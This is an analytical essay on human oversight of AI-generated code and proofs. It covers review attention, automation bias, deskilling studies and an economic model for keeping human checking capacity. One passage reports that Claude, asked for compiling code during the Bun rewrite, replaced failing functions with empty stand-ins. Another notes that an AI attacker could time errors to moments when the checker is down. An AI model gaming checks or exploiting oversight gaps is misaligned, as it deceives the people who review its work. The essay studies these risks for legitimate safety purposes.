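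The decline in attention may be more general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter, reports that human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI. Pull requests with detectable AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a review, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for it.

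Open-source projects are more worrying. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many projects have few maintainers, so there may have been nobody available to review the code.

### What a flat revert rate shows

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo a merged change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat. It fell from 91% to 85%, which is a small change in the share merged, but the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%.

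A stable revert rate is good evidence that obvious breakages have not surged, because staff would probably have noticed and undone them quickly. It is weaker evidence about hidden faults, because a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and developers revert a fifth of those, giving a revert rate of 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 20% but developers revert only a tenth of them, the rate is still 2%.

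The number of bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no records of the underlying problems, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They did find that in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the check would miss a fault that took a month to surface or that a colleague repaired. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

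### Automation bias

By the end of the study, about 84% of the company's pull requests received an automated AI review. These reviews can help the person who reads the code next, but they can also change what that person looks for. The reader may accept the tool's output and miss problems it doesn't flag, a tendency called automation bias.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations, even when instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

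Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as they usually do for programmers with their own code to write.

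A recent experiment on code review found an effect similar to the one seen in people watching instruments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 experts to review programs with or without a review generated by a language model, and recorded more than 50 hours of their work. The experts agreed with most of the issues in the model's review, but those who started from it concentrated on the places it flagged and searched less elsewhere. They reported more minor problems than the experts working alone but no greater number of serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident.

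The sample is small, and better models may flag more of the serious problems. But the better a model's advice usually is, the more reasonable it seems to stop looking after reading it. A reviewer who reads the code before the AI review would at least have searched the whole change before seeing which parts the model flagged.

### A million lines in eleven days

At some point, there is too much code for one person to read. Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, has belonged to Anthropic since December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the work took 11 days and added over a million lines.

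At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read a million lines, or nearly 350 eight-hour days. To finish within the 11 days, they would have had to read more than one line every second without sleeping. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have taken about 217 people reading at once, at ten seconds a line.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching Claude's output for problems and changing its instructions when he found one. For example, he had asked for code that would compile, and Claude began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. He then told the AI reviewers, two of which examined each change, to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Such supervision works well for recurring mistakes, because one new instruction can prevent hundreds of them. The supervisor is much less likely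 to notice a mistake that occurs once in a million lines.

For those, Sumner relied largely on tests. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each a check that the program behaves in a particular way. Because the tests were written in TypeScript rather than Bun's own language, they could run unchanged on both the old and new versions. They included checks for memory leaks and tests that opened as many network connections as the machine allowed or started about 10,000 processes. The new version passed the suite on all six supported platforms (macOS, Linux and Windows, each on two types of processor) before Sumner merged it.

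Passing the test suite shows that the new version behaves as the tests specify. But Bun's developers had run the same tests on every change to the Zig version, which still had memory leaks and crashes. One crash happened when a program reset a compression stream while Bun was still writing to it. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many errors of this kind. However, it does so only in code that follows its strictest rules, and some of the translated code doesn't yet.

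The new version soon reached users. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Unlike most teams that ask AI for new software, Sumner had a working program to compare the result with and a large set of tests that people had developed before the AI system started.

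## Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to check?

Some researchers fear that AI is producing more reviewers who no longer know how to find errors. A shorter queue can help an overloaded reviewer recover, but it doesn't restore a lost skill. The researchers call this problem deskilling, meaning that people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a tool does the work that used to teach and exercise it.

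### Three kinds of loss

A skill can weaken when someone stops using it. Suppose a programmer spent ten years debugging network code and has left that work to an AI system for the past two. To find out whether she has become worse at it, a researcher would have to test her without the tool before and after those two years, and compare her with similar programmers who kept practising. If she has become worse, she can regain the skill through practice, probably faster than she first learned it.

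Relying on AI can also keep a skill from forming. A junior programmer who has always had an AI system to debug his code has no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers have to compare people who learned with the tool to people who learned without it. If he never learned to debug, he needs teaching and time to make mistakes rather than a refresher course.

Even a skilled person may not know a particular proof or codebase. Programmers used to learn a program by writing it. If an AI system wrote it, perhaps nobody on the team knows why, for example, it stores every transaction twice. The team might still pass a general debugging test, so the gap would show up only in questions about that program. Closing it may take only days or weeks of study, but the team has to start again with each new piece of work.

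A manager can easily mistake experts' unfamiliarity with the code for a decline in their skills, and may send them on a debugging course when they need a week with the code.

### Learning a library with an AI assistant

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least once a week for over a year. The engineers didn't know Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something such as a reply over a network.

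The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to work with or without an AI assistant. After a ten-minute warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. The assistant could see the participant's code and would write a correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They had known about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

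Engineers who had the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who didn't scored 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic's summary of the study calls it 17% lower. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the engineers who worked without AI did better than the average engineer who had it. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on a task that took 25 minutes without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

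The quiz concentrated on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. The gap was widest on debugging, the part closest to checking someone else's work. Anthropic suggests that engineers without the assistant learned more about debugging because they made more errors and had to fix them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

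| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Left all the coding to the assistant | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
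| Relied on it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers who had no assistant. The other 12 averaged about 33%. People chose their own way of working, so this gap doesn't establish that good habits prevent AI use from lowering scores. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and those in the last row may have turned to the assistant because they were already stuck. The groups are also tiny, and the best score comes from two people.

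A larger experiment gives better evidence that the way people use AI matters. Osano describes a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues of nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice than students who never had it, but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose version of the tutor gave hints and withheld answers did not do worse in the exam. Here the researchers, not the students, decided how the tutor behaved, so differences in curiosity or ability can't easily explain the result.

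Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens over a career. The engineers took their quiz minutes after the task, and those who had used the assistant might have caught up after a month of working with Trio. They may also have scored low partly because they were unfamiliar with code they had just accepted without reading, a gap they could have closed in an afternoon.

It is hard to isolate the effect of AI in studies outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts training in an elite skill practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with practising with AI. Its tests rule out some other explanations, such as a difference in existing skill, but don't show that AI caused the change.

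### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that people's skills decay when they rely on AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Like a code reviewer, the doctor searches a lot of normal material for a few defects.

Late in 2021, four centres in Poland began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of over 27 years' experience.

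Before they began using AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, on the days without AI, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Doctors call this percentage the adenoma detection rate, but it doesn't measure the share of adenomas they caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. The percentage falls if doctors miss more adenomas or if fewer patients have them.

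The patients may well have differed between the two periods, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work alone could have made doctors hurried or tired. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

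Budzyń and colleagues mention another possibility. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which would happen if their first-quarter rates had been high by chance.

The results with AI are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. Doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 22.4% without it in the same period and 28.4% before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would lower both figures for the second period. Statistical adjustment can't settle the matter, because the reason for the examination was missing for 37% of the patients examined without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most to patients, hardly changed.

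In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, three of the researchers describe the study as hypothesis-generating. That is fair, but others have cited the study less carefully. For example, *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, repeats the two percentages without mentioning any of these objections. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

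### Later studies of colonoscopy

A larger study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is quicker than waiting for a laboratory to identify adenomas.

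| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. Six of the 13 individuals got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what one would expect if AI had no lasting effect. But the study can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to a rate of about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

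The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the tool is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had kept their skill but had got into the habit of waiting for the marker, so they searched less on days when it was off. This is only partly reassuring for programmers, because most of them work with an AI reviewer every day and would be in the Polish doctors' position if it failed.

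A third study, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, covered 53 doctors over three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also learn from three years of ordinary work, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

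### What pilots lose

Pilots have flown with automation for decades, so any loss of skill has had longer to appear. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, or recognising that an instrument had failed.

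For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a manual instrument approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of flying with automation, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways. Still, the results suggest that experience doesn't protect a skill indefinitely. Casner's result matters more for people who check proofs or code, because their work is more like recognising that an instrument has failed than like steering.

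### Knowing one particular system

In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that companies can lose their understanding of a system while its output still looks healthy. A company loses the people who know why the system works as it does, or never hires their successors, and nobody notices until something unusual breaks. Rohde does not measure this loss, but cites a trial that shows the value of such knowledge.

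In 2025 the research organisation METR asked experienced open-source developers to work on large codebases they already knew, with and without AI tools. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the AI overlooked requirements nobody had written down, such as the need to keep working with older versions of other software. A newcomer with the same general ability could easily have approved those suggestions, because the code looked reasonable and seeing the problem required knowing the project's history.

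The developers had presumably learned much of that history by writing and repairing the code. It isn't clear how the next group will learn it if AI does most of that work. They could set out to study it, as Noga Alon and his colleagues did with the unit distance proof. General skill makes this much quicker, so a team whose skills have decayed will also take longer to learn unfamiliar work.

### Bainbridge's argument

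The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation might weaken the people who supervise it. She was writing about industrial plants, where an operator watches a control system and steps in when it fails. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. What is left includes monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong.
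3. To take over, the operator needs skills and knowledge that people maintain by using them often and seeing the results.
4. The automation now does the work that gave the operator this practice.
5. The operator is therefore out of practice when a failure comes, and the situation is likely to be an unusual one that demands more skill than normal.

An operator therefore gets less practice as the automation becomes more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge's argument covers skills that never form as well as skills that decay. The operators of her day had learned by running plants manually, and she warned that the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

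Some of Bainbridge's argument applies less well to proofs and programs. A plant operator may have only minutes to act, while a mathematician can take months and ask for help. Bainbridge's operators also spent most of their time watching a system that was working normally, whereas a code reviewer gets some practice from reading code all day. How much they get depends on how carefully they read. Reviewers who approve more and more changes without comment, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, may be learning little about finding errors.

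Osano argues that judging a proof takes much the same competence as writing one, and that university mathematics students have usually built that competence by writing proofs themselves, often badly at first. If AI writes the proofs, students can hand in good proofs without learning to judge them. Osano concludes that the competence needed to oversee AI is the one that studying with AI is least likely to build.

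He adds that students may not notice. Research on reading comprehension finds only a weak correlation between how well students think they understand technical material and how well they actually do. A student who wrongly believes they follow a proof has no reason to check it again.

Nobody has compared enough competences to show that this one suffers most, so "least likely" goes beyond the evidence. The experiment with the GPT-4 tutor supports the weaker claim that some ways of studying with AI leave students worse at working alone. Osano leaves open whether students must build a skill by hand before they can judge such work, or whether mathematicians have just always taught it that way.

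### What engineers say about their own skills

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared they were losing technical skills. Anthropic called this a "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. Some engineers said they occasionally did a task by hand to maintain their skills. Others said Claude had broadened their skills by letting them work in areas they used to avoid.

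In a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research and Hank Lee of Carnegie Mellon University, summarised in Communications of the ACM, people who worked with generative AI said that tasks felt easier. They had handed some of the problem-solving to the AI and spent more of their effort gathering and combining its answers.

Surveys like these show what people have noticed, but they don't test skill. People can be badly wrong about how AI affects them. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging themselves. Engineers may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much their own skills have declined.

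### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing some skills does little harm. Pocket calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, but schools shifted their focus to number sense, and the general collapse that critics had feared didn't happen. Osano thinks this worked because pupils learned the basics before they relied on calculators, and because calculators could only calculate, so pupils still had to set up the problem and interpret the answer. Generative AI can also attempt those parts, and its errors can appear in fluent prose that gives a beginner no sign that anything is wrong.

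That reply is good when a team relies on an AI system's word, but weaker when a proof assistant does the checking, because its kernel, like a calculator, does one narrow job very reliably. A mathematician who can no longer check a formal proof line by line has lost little, as long as they can still read the specification and tell whether it matches the author's claim.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, they argue, doctors can spend less effort on spotting and more on inspecting the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This may be true, but they go too far in claiming that the study shows reallocation already happening. The study found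 that doctors detected fewer adenomas, but it didn't measure whether they had become better at anything else.

AI can also teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. They reviewed past records of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could account for much of the result. Pedersen and colleagues had expected doctors to keep some of the improvement that came with AI. The inexperienced doctors had a higher rate after the tool was removed than before it was introduced, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. In that study, AI seems to have helped beginners while they were using it but taught them little.

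Senior and junior staff may need different rules. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI often makes senior engineers faster and better, but can harm junior ones, who learn by working with experts. Senior engineers can judge AI output because they learned to program without AI. If they also stop needing junior colleagues for routine work, juniors may lose their usual way of learning.

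### Has anyone measured a long-term loss in checking code or proofs?

None of these studies tested whether AI has made experienced programmers or mathematicians worse at checking, so the claim that it already has is an inference from other evidence. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers on the same day they first used a new library, and Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't settle the long-term effects. The studies that lasted months or years were of doctors, and the engineers who reported losing skills weren't tested.

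The inference is more convincing for beginners than for experts. In two experiments, people who got answers from AI while learning did worse without it, and in one, the gap was largest in debugging. For experts, the evidence from medicine is mixed, and the evidence from pilots suggests that a loss would take years and affect some skills much more than others.

To measure any loss of checking ability directly, researchers would have to test how well the same reviewers find deliberately planted errors without AI, once at the start and again after a year or more. They would also need a comparison group that used no AI throughout that period, and few programming teams could now supply one.

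## How much checking ability must a team keep, and how can it measure it?

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a way to work out how much checking ability a team would need if its usual tools failed. Nobody knows how much of this ability programmers and mathematicians lose by relying on AI. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They imagine an organisation whose staff review changes to important software with the help of an automated checker. Then the checker goes down, or the software changes in a way that the checker can't analyse. The organisation's plan is for experienced staff to take over, and Gan and Gan ask how anyone would know that those staff can still find the errors.

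Code can compile even when a security scanner has failed to analyse it, so a team can keep releasing software without noticing that a check is missing.

### Putting a number on the ability to check

A reviewer can raise their detection rate just by rejecting more work, so Gan and Gan use a measure that also takes account of false alarms. It comes from signal detection theory, and its name is d′ ("d-prime"):

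d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

d′ measures how well a reviewer can tell faulty work from sound work. Suppose faulty items look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but some sound items look bad and some faulty ones look fine. d′ is the difference between how suspicious faulty and sound items look on average, in standard deviations. A reviewer who becomes stricter catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, and their d′ stays the same.

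A reviewer who catches 80% of errors with 5% false alarms has a d′ of 2.49. A reviewer who catches 90% with 20% false alarms has a d′ of 2.12, and so is weaker despite catching more errors. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin scores 0.

Most of Gan and Gan's calculations use d′², the square of d′, because when a person and a tool have independent evidence about the same item, their joint d′² is the sum of their separate values. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people with no special training for the task have a d′² of 0.25, so they catch about 13% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Capability is the additional d′² that people gain from training and practice.

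For example, a team that catches 50% of errors without its checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate, has a d′ of 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 and a capability of 1.645² − 0.25 = 2.46. To catch 90% at the same false-alarm rate, it would need a d′ of 2.926 and a capability of 2.926² − 0.25 = 8.31, about 3.4 times its current capability.

### Why a better checker makes skill less valuable

Suppose this team gains one more unit of capability. By the model's formula, it will catch about 110 more errors in every 1,000 if it has no checker, and about 67 more if it works alongside a modest checker (d′² of 2.25). With an excellent checker (d′² of 16), it will catch only one more, because the team and the checker together were already catching 996.

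That extra unit of skill costs the organisation money, because it must train people or have them do work that AI would do faster. The better the checker, the less the extra skill adds on the days when the checker works, which are most days, so the organisation pays for less skill. Gan and Gan prove this for a two-period version of the decision and find the same pattern when they solve a longer version numerically.

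The organisation in the model foresees that its staff will lose skill, and it pays for all the harm from the errors they miss. It still keeps less skill because this minimises its total expected cost, which is lower with the better checker than with the worse one.

The result holds only if an extra unit of skill prevents fewer errors when the working checker is better. In this model, that condition is always met when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, it is still met if the checker and untrained people together would catch at least half the errors.

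Otherwise, skill and tool can be complements, each making the other more useful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, untrained people in the model catch only about 3% of errors. A first unit of capability raises that by 8 percentage points and a second by 9. Under such a strict limit, most faulty items look slightly suspicious, but not enough to reject. A little evidence from a person or a tool brings many of them closer to the rejection threshold, so a little more is then enough to reject them.

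A tool can also complement skill in a more ordinary way. A scanner that lists 200 possible security holes may be useless to a beginner but very useful to someone who can tell which three are real. Gan and Gan suggest testing for this by checking whether the tool raises d′² more for strong reviewers than for weak ones.

The other important assumption is that people contribute something while the checker is working. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm in which workers' skill helps production only when the AI fails. Better output from a working AI then doesn't by itself make that skill less valuable, but less frequent failures can. Gan and Gan's model seems closer to code review, where a person and an AI reviewer may notice different faults. Singh and colleagues' model is closer to line-by-line checking of formal proofs, since people can add almost nothing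 to the kernel's verdict while the kernel works.

### A simulation with three checkers

Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. Each bears all the harm from missed errors, and each has gone a long time without interruptions before its checker fails. The figures come from a model with invented parameters, not from real teams.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Capability | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
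|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, people lose 15% of their capability each period unless they replace it. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period, and a failed one has an 88% chance of staying down. The checker is therefore unavailable 20% of the time, and each outage lasts about eight periods on average. The model does not specify the length of a period, so it could be a week or a year.

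The organisation with the best checker misses 0.7% of errors while the checker works and 78.5% when it first fails, compared with 87.4% for untrained people. The organisation has stopped all routine practice and kept only a little training, because the first few units of training take fewer resources in the model than practice does. It starts rebuilding as soon as the checker fails, so it has nearly caught up after ten periods. Real teams might recover more slowly, since training in the simulation takes effect after one period.

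Over a long history, an organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors on average, 8.8% against 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions, however, it misses more, 41.3% against 23.0%. Whether the best checker is the better choice depends on whether the organisation can tolerate a short period of very poor checking, and a bank might reasonably answer that differently from a games company.

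An organisation that can't accept weak unaided checking could require its staff to always be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker. In the simulation, this requirement adds no cost for the organisations with the weakest and middle checkers, whose staff already have enough skill. For the organisation with the best checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81, which is still well below the 1.20 and 1.84 for the other two. On these numbers, it makes sense to buy the best checker and spend some of the savings on keeping staff skilled.

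A floor also matters if someone might introduce errors on purpose. Gan and Gan point out that an attacker, who could be a person or an AI system, would choose the moment when the checker fails. With the best checker and no floor, 78.5% of the attacker's attempts would then succeed, far more than the 8.8% average. The 50% floor helps, but not against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of detection, all five out of five attempts would be caught only about 3% of the time.

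How much a team should prepare depends on how long its checker's failures last, as well as on the share of the time it is available. A checker that is down for one random day in five and one that is down for two months and then works for eight are both unavailable a fifth of the time, but the second has much longer failures. With the middle checker, a first unit of capability is worth 2.46 in the model's cost units when failures are scattered at random. When failures come in long spells, it is worth 4.38 during a failure, because the team can expect to be without the checker for a while, and 1.98 the rest of the time.

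### Why organisations may keep too little skill

All three organisations above bear all the harm from the errors they miss, but software companies often don't, because customers who lose data or money may never be compensated. In the simulation, an organisation with the middle checker keeps a capability of 2.46 if it bears all the harm, but only 0.57 if it bears 30%. When the checker first fails, the organisation catches 50% of errors in the first case and 23% in the second.

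Customers might pay more for a supplier whose staff can check the AI's work, but they can't easily tell which suppliers those are. Bauer (2026) argues in *The Institutional Window* that when AI makes everyone's work look good, the work no longer shows how skilled the supplier is. A supplier could show its skill by promising to pay large damages for errors, since a skilled team would miss fewer errors and so expect to pay less. But Bauer argues that the law often limits such promises, for example where courts refuse to enforce damages far above any legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, chose the parameters of the paper's model to fit published evidence and did not estimate the legal effects directly, so this is a reasoned argument rather than a finding about real contracts.

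Firms also lose their investment in training when staff leave. Singh and colleagues show that this can reduce training, but not always, because people may prefer an employer that lets them build skills. If that preference is strong, the firm may invest most in workers who are already almost as good as the AI, since they value extra skill most. Without this competition for staff, it would invest most in the least skilled. Beginners could therefore miss out on training at the firms that compete hardest for staff. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as firms stop offering junior work, there will later be fewer experts to check AI.

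Individual reviewers have a similar problem. Suppose a company pays a reviewer $10 for each item that ends up correct, and the AI gets 10% of items wrong. Careful checking that catches every error earns the reviewer an average of $1 more per item than approving everything. If the AI improves until it gets only 0.1% wrong, careful checking earns an average of one cent more per item, and the company would have to pay $1,000 per correct item to restore the $1 incentive.

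Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem, though the cost may rise more slowly under some rules. They suggest deliberately giving reviewers some wrong AI outputs and paying a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of items are deliberately wrong and the bonus is $20, careful checking earns an average of $1 more per item, however good the AI is.

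This works in theory because the reviewer can't tell which items carry a bonus without checking them. Yin and colleagues tested it on survey and protein data, but they assumed how reviewers would respond to the payments. Real reviewers also care about their reputation and their colleagues, and many are salaried, so the problem is probably less severe than the arithmetic suggests. But reviewers are still unlikely to keep searching carefully for errors they almost never find.

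### How long the ability has to last

A team that loses its checker needs enough skill to manage until new training takes effect. Suppose that people lose 10% of their skill each period and that training has no effect until four periods after the checker fails. The team must make the current decision and the next three with the skill it already has. If it starts with exactly the skill it needs, it will have 90%, 81% and then 72.9% of that for the next three decisions. To have enough for the last one, it must start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372 times the requirement.

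A team that wants to catch 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate has a requirement of 8.31, so it needs a starting capability of 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4. This figure is calculated from the model, and Gan and Gan chose the 10% loss and the four-period wait only as an example. With the 15% loss from their simulation, the starting capability would be about 13.5.

A team with a capability of 11.4 would catch about 96% of errors when its checker failed and still catch 90% at the fourth decision. A team that began with 8.31 would fall from 90% to about 81%. A plan to retrain people after a failure doesn't help with the decisions they have to make before the training works.

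The team may need less than this. Training already under way could take effect during the wait, or checking by hand could keep skills from fading. The team could also bring in outside experts or postpone its decisions. Mathematicians can often leave a proof unpublished for a few months, but a company with a serious security hole may have to release a fix the same day. It makes sense to keep the reserve for decisions that can't wait.

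### Accepting more false alarms

A team that loses its checker can also become stricter. In the simulation, the organisation with the middle checker catches 50.0% of errors unaided at a 5% false-alarm rate, but 78.9% at 20%. For the organisation with the best checker, the same change raises detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%. The reviewers catch more errors because they reject, delay or pass on more of the work they aren't sure about, not because they have become more skilled.

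Suppose 1,000 changes arrive during the interruption and 20 are faulty. At the 5% rate, the organisation with the middle checker catches 10 of the faulty changes and wrongly holds back 49 sound ones. At the 20% rate, it catches about 16 and wrongly holds back 196. Each extra error caught brings about 25 extra false alarms. The higher rate could be worth using for changes to a payment system, but probably not for changes to a button's colour. It also works only if someone has time to deal with the changes reviewers hold back, or if those changes can wait until the checker returns.

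A stricter policy, which rejects more sound work, greatly reduces the skill a team must keep in reserve. Catching 90% of errors takes a capability of 8.31 at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 4.26 at 20%. Multiplying 4.26 by 1.372 to cover the four-period wait gives about 5.8, roughly half the earlier 11.4. A team that plans to switch to a stricter policy should agree on it in advance, because reviewers who suddenly reject four times as much sound work will face complaints.

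### A test that a team could run

Ordinary work rarely shows how well people check without AI, so a team has to take the tool away to find out. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which all but 1% of developers had experience of AI review. Of the 996 who described how they used AI for reviewing, 79% used it to understand changes or guide their review.

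Gan and Gan recommend starting with a particular kind of error, such as a missing permission check, and deciding what information reviewers would still have if the checker failed. The team then needs cases for which it knows the right answer. Natural errors may be too rare, so it can use seeded errors, which are known errors planted in otherwise verified work. It also needs error-free cases to measure false alarms.

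The team could then run the test as follows:

1. Reviewers assess a mixture of faulty and clean cases without the checker, which gives their unaided d′.
2. The same reviewers assess new, comparable cases with the checker.
3. The checker assesses the cases alone.
4. The team repeats all of this with new cases after several months, and records how much practice and training people have had.

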